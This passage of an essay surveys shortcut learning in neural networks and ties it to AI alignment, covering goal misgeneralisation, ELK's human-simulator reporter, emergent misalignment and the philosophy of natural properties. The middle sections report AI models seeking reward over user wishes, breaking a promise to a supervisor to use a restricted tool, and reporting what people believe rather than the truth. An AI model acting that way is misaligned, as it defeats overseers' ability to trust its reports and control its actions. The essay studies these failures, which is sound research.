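Si and colleagues conclude that the base version tends to prefer shallow features, but the figures for inference only partly support this. Its strongest preference was for genre, which is hardly a shallow word cue, and it did not favour negation. It may also have been poor at the intended tasks, since across inference, question answering and toxicity its predictions matched the standard labels only about 52% of the time, even when half of the examples fitted only those labels.

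The tuned version's preference for entailment is unhelpful when the task is to sort sentence pairs by shared words or negation. Even when half of the examples fit only the negation rule, the model followed entailment about 65% of the time.

### Word cues in current models

Recent large models still do better when a dataset contains word cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them on inference pairs with all the nouns removed. Since this often leaves too little information for a person to answer, a model that relied on the full meaning should do little better than chance. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept:

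*R* = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance)

They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, which left less room for word cues.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy, intact | MultiNLI share kept | ANLI accuracy, intact | ANLI share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
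| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

With the nouns removed, GPT-4o still scored about 60% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives 33%. All seven large models that answered directly kept much more of their performance on MultiNLI than on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both, but it was the only reasoning model tested, and its results come from only 400 items per task.

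The models might instead have memorised MultiNLI during pretraining. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of pretraining text for the premises. They found 72% of those from the first round of ANLI but only 21% of those from MultiNLI, and models were no more robust on pairs whose premises were in the collection. They also built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, too recent to be in any model's training data. When they removed nouns from these pairs, all eight models kept more of their performance on pairs written in MultiNLI's style than on those without its cues. Removing function words such as "no" instead reversed this advantage.

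This is good evidence that word cues, rather than memorisation, explain the accuracy that remains without nouns. Like the results with shuffled photographs, it doesn't show how often the models rely on those cues when the input is intact. None of the eight models came from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Shared words still affect how language models represent sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that used similar words but had a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor was sometimes closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was, at every depth of the network. Models trained to compare meanings almost always placed the paraphrase closer when the distractor named a different entity, but did so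 less reliably when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The study summarised each sentence by averaging its word representations or taking the last one, and either method may lose information that the model would use to answer a question.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were generally less accurate at drawing inferences from metaphors when the two sentences in a pair shared fewer words. But the sentences in those pairs also tended to be longer, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in accuracy came from the shared words.

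### Does pretraining remove the bias?

These results suggest that pretraining changes which features are simple for a network but doesn't remove the bias towards simple ones. In the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, pretrained models still tended to use whichever feature was easier to extract. Sometimes this was a grammatical feature that pretraining had made easy to extract. On the description-length account, pretraining would shorten the rule that fine-tuning still has to add.

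Warstadt and colleagues' results fit this explanation if lightly pretrained models can learn grammatical features but need more examples. Their accuracy scores can't confirm this, because they measure how well a model learned a feature, not how quickly. Pretraining might also teach a preference for grammatical features that doesn't depend on how easily the model can extract them. Prompting needs a somewhat different explanation, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Si and colleagues suggest that a model may partly be recognising a familiar task instead of learning a new rule from the examples in the prompt.

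A model's size appears to affect its reliance on word cues less than its training does. OLMo 3 32B and OLMo 3 7B were trained on the same data, and the larger model scored ten points higher on intact ANLI pairs. But when nouns were removed from MultiNLI, both kept almost the same share of their performance. By contrast, more pretraining text made RoBERTa more likely to choose grammatical rules, and instruction tuning appears to have moved GPT-3 towards entailment.

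The training objective can also affect whether a model learns a shortcut. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that today's language models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". One of their examples is turning a statement such as "The man who is tall can swim" into a question. The grammatical rule moves "can" to the front, while a rule based only on word order might move "is", because it comes first. Earlier recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order, but in a 2025 experiment that Futrell and Mahowald cite, models trained on the same dataset with a different objective learned the grammatical rule.

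## Unintended goals and readings in trained agents and assistants

The shortcuts described so far produced wrong labels. An agent that acts over many steps can instead pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and an assistant that answers questions can learn an unintended interpretation of what its developers are asking for. As in the earlier cases, training does not single out the intended goal, because several goals can get a perfect score. But a goal's simplicity is harder to measure than that of a colour or a digit, and in some of the best-known arguments it is assumed rather than measured.

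### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a number called the reward, without being given the right answers. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so agents earned the same reward whether they learned to get the coin or to go right.

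When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. The reward was correct, since it was always for the coin.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. Let *p*_agt(τ) be the probability of that path for an agent pursuing one of a range of possible goals, and *p*_dev(τ) its probability for a device with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

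*p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ)

On a small grid, this calculation put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, a second network trained on the same levels to estimate future reward, had learned a different shortcut. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

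Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomness reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level. A maze game needed more variety, because agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region around it.

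Another remedy uses levels that give the agent no information about reward, much as *Diversify and Disambiguate* uses unlabelled pictures. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent kept learning in such levels, where the coin was in a different place, and came to pursue the coin.

### Is "go right" simpler?

Langosco and colleagues say only that going right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn", and they did not measure the simplicity of either goal. Their guess is plausible because an agent can go right without recognising a coin, but it still has to process the picture to avoid enemies.

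They also suggest that an agent might learn the wrong goal because it can achieve that goal more often. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Collecting keys is not obviously a simpler goal than opening chests, but the agent can achieve it more often.

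Whether an agent favours colour or shape depends on which colours and shapes it must choose between. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which fits the preference for colour in Scimeca and colleagues' pictures. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally mattered more than colour for agents that also moved through mazes, towards objects such as red crosses and black rings. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and the colour black the weakest. Brown and Young call the influential features "salient", but they infer salience from the agents' choices, so it cannot independently explain those choices.

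They trained 108 agents, most of them on one goal and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object, fitted on some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two goals.

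These preferences also depended on the order of training. An agent that first learned to seek red crosses and then black crosses would already value the cross shape, so it would come to value black less than if black had appeared with a new shape. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. The easiest goal for a network to learn therefore depends partly on the goals it already has.

### Reporting the truth or a person's answer

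A program that answers questions is usually meant to tell the truth. But people can reward only what they believe to be true, so the program could instead learn to say what people will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will record, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, and the predictor might have information about the tampering that never appears in the pictures.

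To get at that information, one could train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People would supply the training answers for situations they can judge. Two reporters would fit those answers:

| Situation | In training | Direct translator says | Human simulator says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present and visible | Yes | Present | Present |
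| Diamond gone and visibly missing | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, but a faked picture shows it | No | Gone | Present |

The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator estimates what a person would say after watching the predicted video.

The simulator may be simpler than the translator, which has to find whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to "diamond" and "present". If the predictor's concepts are unlike human ones, the rule connecting the two could be very long, and it might get longer as the predictor improves. The simulator needs only the predicted video and a model of how people interpret videos. A predictor that has learned about people may already contain most of that model, so the reporter would have little to add.

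One reply is that the translator can reuse the predictor's work too. If the predictor has already computed the diamond's location, the translator only has to retrieve it, while the simulator has to compute it again from the video. A penalty on computing time might then favour the translator. This depends on how directly the predictor represents the diamond, which nobody can determine before the system exists.

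Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The simulator's answers depend only on the video, so they should vary less. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would vary as required without being true. When simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating.

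Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the training cases. A simulator that reproduces their mistakes needs no corrections, while an honest translator needs about 0.08 bits of correction per answer. Even if the translator were 10,000 bits shorter, the simulator would give the shorter total description after about 124,000 answers, by the description-length formula. The unintended rule would fit the data better, as with the ink marks on skin lesions.

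Christiano and colleagues therefore identify a way that training could fail, but do not measure how likely it is. Researchers could adapt Lovering and colleagues' method to test this in a small system where the truth is known. They could train one reporter on true answers and another on human answers, including cases of tampering, and compare how many examples each needs. Even a result in the translator's favour would not be conclusive, because other readings of the predictor's state might also fit every training answer.

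### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Two rules fit the training data, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice", and ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general one. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two rules directly in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025).

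They first had to produce a model that followed the narrow rule. They did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = error on the medical data + β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects. The model could therefore represent the narrow rule, but did not learn it in ordinary training.

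The researchers then compared the two solutions in two ways:

- Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model. The general solution reached a lower loss with a change of the same size.
- Stability is how well a solution survives random disturbance. When the researchers added noise, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster.

The strong feature in the two-weight model is likewise the more efficient one. The stability test resembles the one Scimeca and colleagues ran on colour and shape.

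This evidence is much better than the evidence for CoinRun or the human simulator, because the researchers had both solutions and measured them. They measured how hard each rule was to reach from a particular pretrained model. The general rule is also shorter in English, since it leaves out "about medicine", but that may be a coincidence. The researchers found that the general solution had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that pretraining had already made the distinction between harmful and harmless answers prominent in the model. The medical rule might be easier to learn for a network without that distinction.

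Broad generalisation can also be useful. In a realistic reinforcement-learning setup, OpenAI included a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It reports evidence that such training can make models more beneficial across a range of uses.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, using a grader, such as another model or a program that runs tests on code, to score each answer. The rules "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls following the second rule reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for a random odd number saw a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers,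 and answered 4.

Models may distrust a claim like that when it appears in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by further training. Their method is a shifted test for goals:

1. They write synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks which imply that the grader rewards one feature, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, and that users or developers prefer the opposite.
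2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the feature.

The result is the

grader gap = rate(grader wants it, others do not) − rate(others want it, grader does not)

A model that ignores both parties scores zero. A model that has only become more aware of the feature also scores zero, because both copies read about it.

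Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the run. Gaps between other parties, including a fictional European regulation, stayed small. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise:

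| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. An ordinary honesty test with a grader known to reward honesty would therefore have ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its grading raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. On short programming tasks, models trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each showed the largest gap for the party they were trained to flatter. The method doesn't show whether a model follows the grader as an end in itself or to protect some other goal.

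Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. The training runs differ, so the result doesn't contradict the o3 findings, but it limits how far they generalise.

### When variety favours the wrong rule

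Nobody in these experiments measured whether reward-seeking is simpler than serving the user. One explanation for its growth doesn't need it to be simple. If a share *p* of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers earn Δ more reward on average than the rest, a small step of training changes *p* roughly in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)Δ

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The equation does not require the trait to cause the reward. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms that a trait that merely accompanies rewarded behaviour becomes more common, as long as at least one answer shows it at the start.

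Van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general account of such pressures in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a successful strategy doubles its odds, relative to unsuccessful behaviour, with every 100 rounds of training in which it can be used. Reward-seeking works in every environment but starts out a thousand times rarer than a trick that works in only one. After 2,000 rounds in the trick's environment, the odds of both have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still a thousand times more common. If the 2,000 rounds are instead spread evenly over 20 environments, each with its own trick, the odds of each trick double once, while those of reward-seeking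 double 20 times, making it about 500 times more common than any one trick.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate however rare it was at the start. In both cases, a strategy wins because it is useful in more places, even if it was initially much less likely than the alternatives.

Variety had the opposite effect in CoinRun, where it led agents to the intended goal. Moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end of the level, and the reward stayed with the coin. Adding new kinds of task for a language model does not separate the user's wishes from the grader's scores if every task's grader mostly rewards what users want. When a flaw in the grader makes its scores differ from what users want, the model is rewarded for following the grader. The extra tasks then discourage tricks that work in only one kind of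 task, but they also favour reward-seeking over the intended rule.

Doing what the user wants works across environments, so varied environments should also favour it over narrow tricks. It could beat reward-seeking if it started out far more common and the graders made few mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could favour other motivations besides wanting reward, some of them at least as plausible. The grader gap would not necessarily distinguish these motivations, since several of them could lead a model to follow its grader's preferences.

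## Simple, natural and intended: three notions told apart

A network that labels cows by the grass beneath them has learned the wrong rule, but the rule relies on an ordinary property, since green things do resemble each other. Most of the shortcuts described so far also rely on ordinary properties, so it is hard to say what is wrong with them except that nobody intended the network to use them.

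Philosophers call a property natural if the things that share it are really alike in some respect, rather than arbitrarily grouped. The word does not mean that the property occurs in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being made entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is more natural than being a cappuccino. On this view, the ranking does not depend on human interests and would have been the same if intelligent life had never existed.

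### Green and grue

The best-known unnatural property is Goodman's invented colour, "grue". Choose a date in the future, such as January 1, 2030. Under Goodman's original definition, which Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, also adopts, an object is grue if

- it is green and someone first sees it before that date, or
- it is blue and nobody sees it before that date.

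Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds first seen after 2030 will be green, and the second that they will be blue. Neither requires any stone to change colour. Goodman called a property projectible if examined cases can support conclusions about unexamined ones. Green seems to be projectible and grue does not, and he asked what makes the difference.

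The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because it is written in terms of "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if first seen before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first seen before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" mentions a date.

Comparing the lengths of the hypotheses runs into the same difficulty because length, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the language. *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors* (Avni, 2024) gives the example of twenty zeros followed by endless ones. A program for this sequence takes 55 characters in an ordinary notation but only 13 in a language with a built-in command for it. That makes it simpler than an endless run of zeros, which takes 19.

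Goodman answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and justify their conclusions, but have never used "grue" that way. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this leaves open whether the preference for "green" is a historical accident. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought it was not, arguing that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful for their ancestors' survival. Seventy years after Goodman's book, according to Scorzato, no solution has won wide acceptance.

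Scorzato's proposal starts from measurement. A colorimeter can show whether an emerald is green, but checking whether it is grue also requires a record of when somebody first saw it. A network that receives only a photograph has no such record, so it could not apply "grue" even if the labels fitted it. Nor could it apply "cow-shaped until 2030 and camel-shaped afterwards", although that property fits all hundred photographs of cows and camels. This is one reason real shortcuts tend to be colours, tokens and words rather than properties like grue.

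### Natural properties and what words refer to

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, first counts any class of things as a property, however mixed the class. Any two things then share infinitely many properties, whether they are duplicates or utterly different. To explain resemblance, Lewis picks out a small minority of properties as natural. Things resemble each other by sharing natural properties, which are also the ones that matter to what things can cause.

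Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis expects physics to identify the perfectly natural properties, with mass and charge as likely examples. Other properties are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in terms of these. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis ranks being silver above being metal, metal above green, and green above grue. Even grue ranks far above most classes, which are jumbles. Cats, pencils and puddles are only "moderately elite", because a long chain of definitions connects them to physics.

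Lewis used this ranking to explain how words come to have definite meanings. Suppose that someone has only ever added small numbers. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", a rule invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In one version, quaddition gives *x* + *y* if the sum is below 57 and gives 5 otherwise:

| Numbers | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
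| 40 and 30 | 70 | 5 |

Lewis holds that she means addition, because all cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. A word's reference depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidates are. When use leaves the reference open, the more natural candidate is the better one.

A word doesn't always refer to the most natural property. People can define "grue" and then talk about grue things, because their use of the word outweighs the property's unnaturalness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this account of reference as a simplification that Lewis considered close enough to the truth for his purposes. It also reports that many philosophers find the notion of naturalness too unclear to be helpful, and that some think it projects human concerns onto the world.

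### What the task-setters would say

One way to identify the intended rule is to ask how the people who set the task would label new cases. The makers of a cow classifier would label a cow on a beach "cow", even if none of them had ever thought about beaches.

The answer the task-setters "would give" should mean the one they would give if they knew the facts of the case and had time to think. Otherwise, a good enough model of a cow might fool them, or they might not bother to answer a tedious question. Lewis raises a similar problem about arithmetic, where someone who means to add may give up when the numbers get too big. Even with these conditions, some cases may have no answer, such as a bronze statue of a cow if nobody has decided whether it should count.

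The intended feature may also differ from the salient one, which is the one people notice first. The two often coincide, as they do for most people who look at the hundred photographs. But for a surveyor who wants to sort pasture from desert, the intended feature is the ground, however eye-catching the animals are. On a chest X-ray, an untrained person will probably notice the side marker before any sign of pneumonia. People tend to name the shape in cue-conflict images, which shows that they find shape salient, but this doesn't mean that a program for sorting fabrics should use it.

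### Six features compared

The table compares six features on three questions. "Simple" means easy for a network to extract from its input. The answers about intention assume that the tasks are recognising animals, diagnosing pneumonia and judging whether one sentence entails another.

| Feature | Simple for the network? | Natural? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green ground | Yes. Averaging the colours of pixels is nearly enough. | Moderately. Green things share a real likeness. | No, but it would be for a survey of pasture. |
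| Hospital mark | Probably. It is a small object that looks much the same each time. | The token's metal and shape are fairly natural. Coming from a particular hospital is not. | No. |
| Texture, such as fur | Probably. A small window of the picture is enough. | Moderately. Furry surfaces have a similar structure. | Partly. Fur belongs to the animal but does not define it. |
| Words shared by two sentences | Probably. Finding them takes matching but no grammar. | Slightly. Repetition is a real likeness, but convention decides what counts as a word. | No. |
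| Pixel patterns people cannot see | Unclear, although networks learn them readily. | Disputed. | Usually not. |
| Being a cow | Less so than green ground. The network has to combine many pixels. | Moderately. Cows share anatomy and ancestry. | Yes, but not for a survey of pasture. |

The answers about naturalness are judgements, since nobody has a way to measure it. The hospital mark needs two judgements because how the mark looks and which hospital it indicates are different properties. Lewis lists being owned by a particular person among the properties that correspond to no genuine shared feature, and coming from a particular hospital is much the same. A network can therefore use a fairly natural property, the look of a metal token, as a sign of a very unnatural one.

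### A shortcut can be as natural as the intended rule

Lewis ranks green below metal and puts cats in the middle of the scale, but he does not say how a colour compares with an animal. A colour seems to have a shorter physical definition than an animal. A surface is green, roughly, if it mainly reflects light from a certain range of wavelengths, whereas a definition of "cow" would have to cover anatomy, genes and ancestry.

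On the other side, Lewis says that a property is more natural if it belongs only to things with clear boundaries, such as animals. Cows also have much more in common than green things do. Philosophers who write about natural kinds, such as chemical elements and species, widely deny that white things form one, because white things share nothing important apart from their colour. But a property can mark a real similarity even if the things that share it have little else in common.

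The length of a definition may not even measure naturalness. The philosopher Theodore Sider objected that both "green" and "grue" may need infinitely long definitions in the terms of basic physics, which would make them equally natural by this measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* calls it an entirely open question whether Lewis's measure succeeds.

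Because the network classifies pictures, the properties to compare are "picture with green in its lower half" and "picture of a cow". Defining the second requires specifying both what a cow is and what makes a pattern of pixels a picture of one, so the first property may well be at least as natural.

The surveyor's case shows that a shortcut can be at least as natural as the intended rule, whichever property is more natural. The surveyor and someone who counts cows have different aims, but their aims don't affect how natural each property is. The more natural property is therefore a shortcut for one of them, and if the two properties are equally natural, each person faces a shortcut as natural as the rule they intend.

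An intended rule can also be unnatural. If a café wanted an app to count only cappuccinos, a learner that always chose the most natural rule to fit its training photographs might settle on "drink with white foam" and count lattes too.

This is consistent with Lewis's account of reference, which gives weight to use as well as naturalness. People apply the word "cow" on farms, in books and in conversation, and this wider use excludes grass. The labels on the hundred photographs are a tiny part of that use, and by themselves they do not rule out either candidate.

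### Patterns that people cannot see

A picture altered too slightly for a person to notice can make a network give a confident wrong answer. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. In a well-known case, a network labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Pictures made to fool one network often fooled others trained on different data into giving the same wrong label. This would be surprising if, as many researchers at first suspected, each network was reacting to noise it had memorised from its own training data.

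Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations contain patterns that really do predict the labels. They call these features "non-robust" because slight changes to a picture can reverse them. Robust features, such as a clear outline, survive such changes. Their main experiment relabelled a whole training set:

1. They trained a network in the ordinary way on the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10.
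2. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly so that the network would give it a different label. A dog, for example, might become a "cat".
3. They recorded the new label as the correct one. In one version they did this consistently, so that every dog became a "cat", every cat a "bird", and so on.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with the new labels.
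5. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. Yet Ilyas and colleagues report that the new network classified 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The consistent version has the same structure as the cows and camels. Two rules fit the new training set, one based on the visible animal and one based on the invisible pattern:

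| Photograph of a dog | Rule based on what is visible | Rule based on the invisible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, in training | cat | cat |
| Ordinary, in the test | cat | dog |

A network that followed only the visible rule would have got every test photograph wrong. The 44% accuracy must therefore come from patterns that people cannot see but that also occur in ordinary photographs.

In another experiment that Buckner describes, the same researchers built a training set designed to leave out the non-robust features. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the invisible patterns had been helping them.

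The computer scientist Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels and then been used to make the altered pictures, so its knowledge could have passed to the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the knowledge could have passed only through the non-robust features. That is a good reply to the charge that the patterns are useless noise, though it doesn't settle whether they come from the animals, from the way people took and stored the photographs, or from the way networks process images.

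### Real properties or artefacts?

Buckner takes up this last possibility. He uses "artefact" to mean a regular, repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Such a pattern can carry information, but it is easy to misread.

The Doppler effect is one of his comparison cases. The pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, although the horn does not change. Someone who didn't know about the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn had changed. Weather forecasters use the effect to estimate how fast a storm is approaching.

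The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what happens in a network. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly between two values, but it overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot is a reliable sign of where the jump is, but it makes the signal look higher than it is. In a recording of a heartbeat, it might help someone find the phases of each beat, but it could cause a serious error if a doctor used the recording to set the voltage of a pacemaker. Whether an artefact counts as an error therefore depends partly on the purpose.

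Neural networks are known to produce artefacts. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures, and researchers traced these to the step size of one operation in the network. Knowing the cause, they could predict and reduce the patterns.

Buckner uses bird plumage as an example on the other side. Many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so they can see contrasts in feathers that people cannot. Those contrasts are real properties of the feathers. The invisible patterns in photographs might be real in the same way, and the fact that people cannot see a pattern is no evidence that it is an artefact.

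This example also separates two senses of "natural". Buckner calls the invisible patterns non-natural in Quine's sense, because evolution did not equip people to notice them. Quine's sense is close to what this section has called salience. In Lewis's sense, a pattern nobody can see could still be highly natural, as electric charge is.

To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data. A pattern that turns up with every method is less likely to be an artefact of any one. But it is hard to know what to vary, because networks that look different may share the design choice that produces the artefact. Adversarial examples that transfer between networks are therefore only moderate evidence that the patterns are real.

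The patterns may not all be of one type. Buckner discusses a proposal by the researcher Gabriel Goh, who described two possibilities:

- An ensemble combines many weak, fragile features into one that is useful and robust. Buckner thinks that a mature science might want to keep these.
- A containment mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner compares it to grue, because one could always replace it with a more reliable feature that predicts at least as well.

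*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) instead distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. Others respond to quirks of the dataset that are unrelated to robust features. A small pattern entangled with a cat's visible features is arguably a real property of cats, whereas a trace of image compression that happens to occur in cat pictures is not. The paper argues that non-robust features may be easier to interpret than adversarial examples make them seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the original claim more directly, and describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

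The people who set a task might not want a network to use a pattern, even if the pattern proves to be real. Someone who wants photographs sorted as people would sort them has good reason to reject a feature that an imperceptible change can reverse, but a biologist predicting how proteins fold might welcome such a feature. Buckner speculates that networks succeed at predicting folding by using patterns spread along the whole protein, which people may never be able to grasp.

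## Do machine biases track natural or intended meanings?

The experiments on shortcut learning suggest an argument that the built-in preferences of neural networks are a poor guide to what people mean:

1. Training data often fit both an intended rule and an unintended one.
2. A neural network then tends to learn whichever rule is simplest for it.
3. The simplest rule is often not the intended one.
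4. So the biases of neural networks do not track intended meanings.

### Do the premises hold?

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise, but some well-known shortcuts are not part of it. Knowing which hospital an X-ray in the pooled data came from, or whether there is ink around a skin lesion, improves the best possible prediction, so even a learner with no preference for simple rules would use these cues. Their use is due to a problem with the data and is not evidence about the network's bias. The relevant evidence comes from cases where the shortcut and the intended rule fit the data equally well, such as the paired digits and vehicles, and cases where the intended rule fits slightly better, such as Waterbirds.

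The second premise is roughly true if "simplest" means easiest for that particular network to extract. It is false under some other definitions, since a faint pixel is a very simple cue and gradient descent still favoured the digit's shape. It also depends on the amount of data, because a network can favour a longer rule over a shorter one once there are enough examples. The successful predictions by Marty and colleagues show that "easiest to extract" can mean more than "whatever the network learned", so the premise need not be circular.

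Support for the third premise depends largely on who chose the tasks. Shah and colleagues paired a simple digit with a complex photograph of a vehicle, but nothing in their data makes the vehicle the intended feature. If the researchers had wanted a digit classifier, the same network would have succeeded. Such experiments show that networks prefer the simpler feature, but not how often this is a mistake. Results are mixed on tasks that people set for their own reasons. BERT relied on shared words instead of entailment, while GPT-3 labelled reviews by sentiment even when topic fitted the examples equally well.

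### What it would take to track an intention

In a strong sense, a bias tracks intentions only if a different intention would have led the learner to a different rule. No learner that sees only the hundred photographs can meet this standard, because the surveyor and the cow-counter supply identical pictures and labels. Any given network will therefore learn the same rule for both. A person given the photographs without instructions couldn't meet the standard either. The conclusion is true in this sense, but it follows from the first premise alone and applies to every learner.

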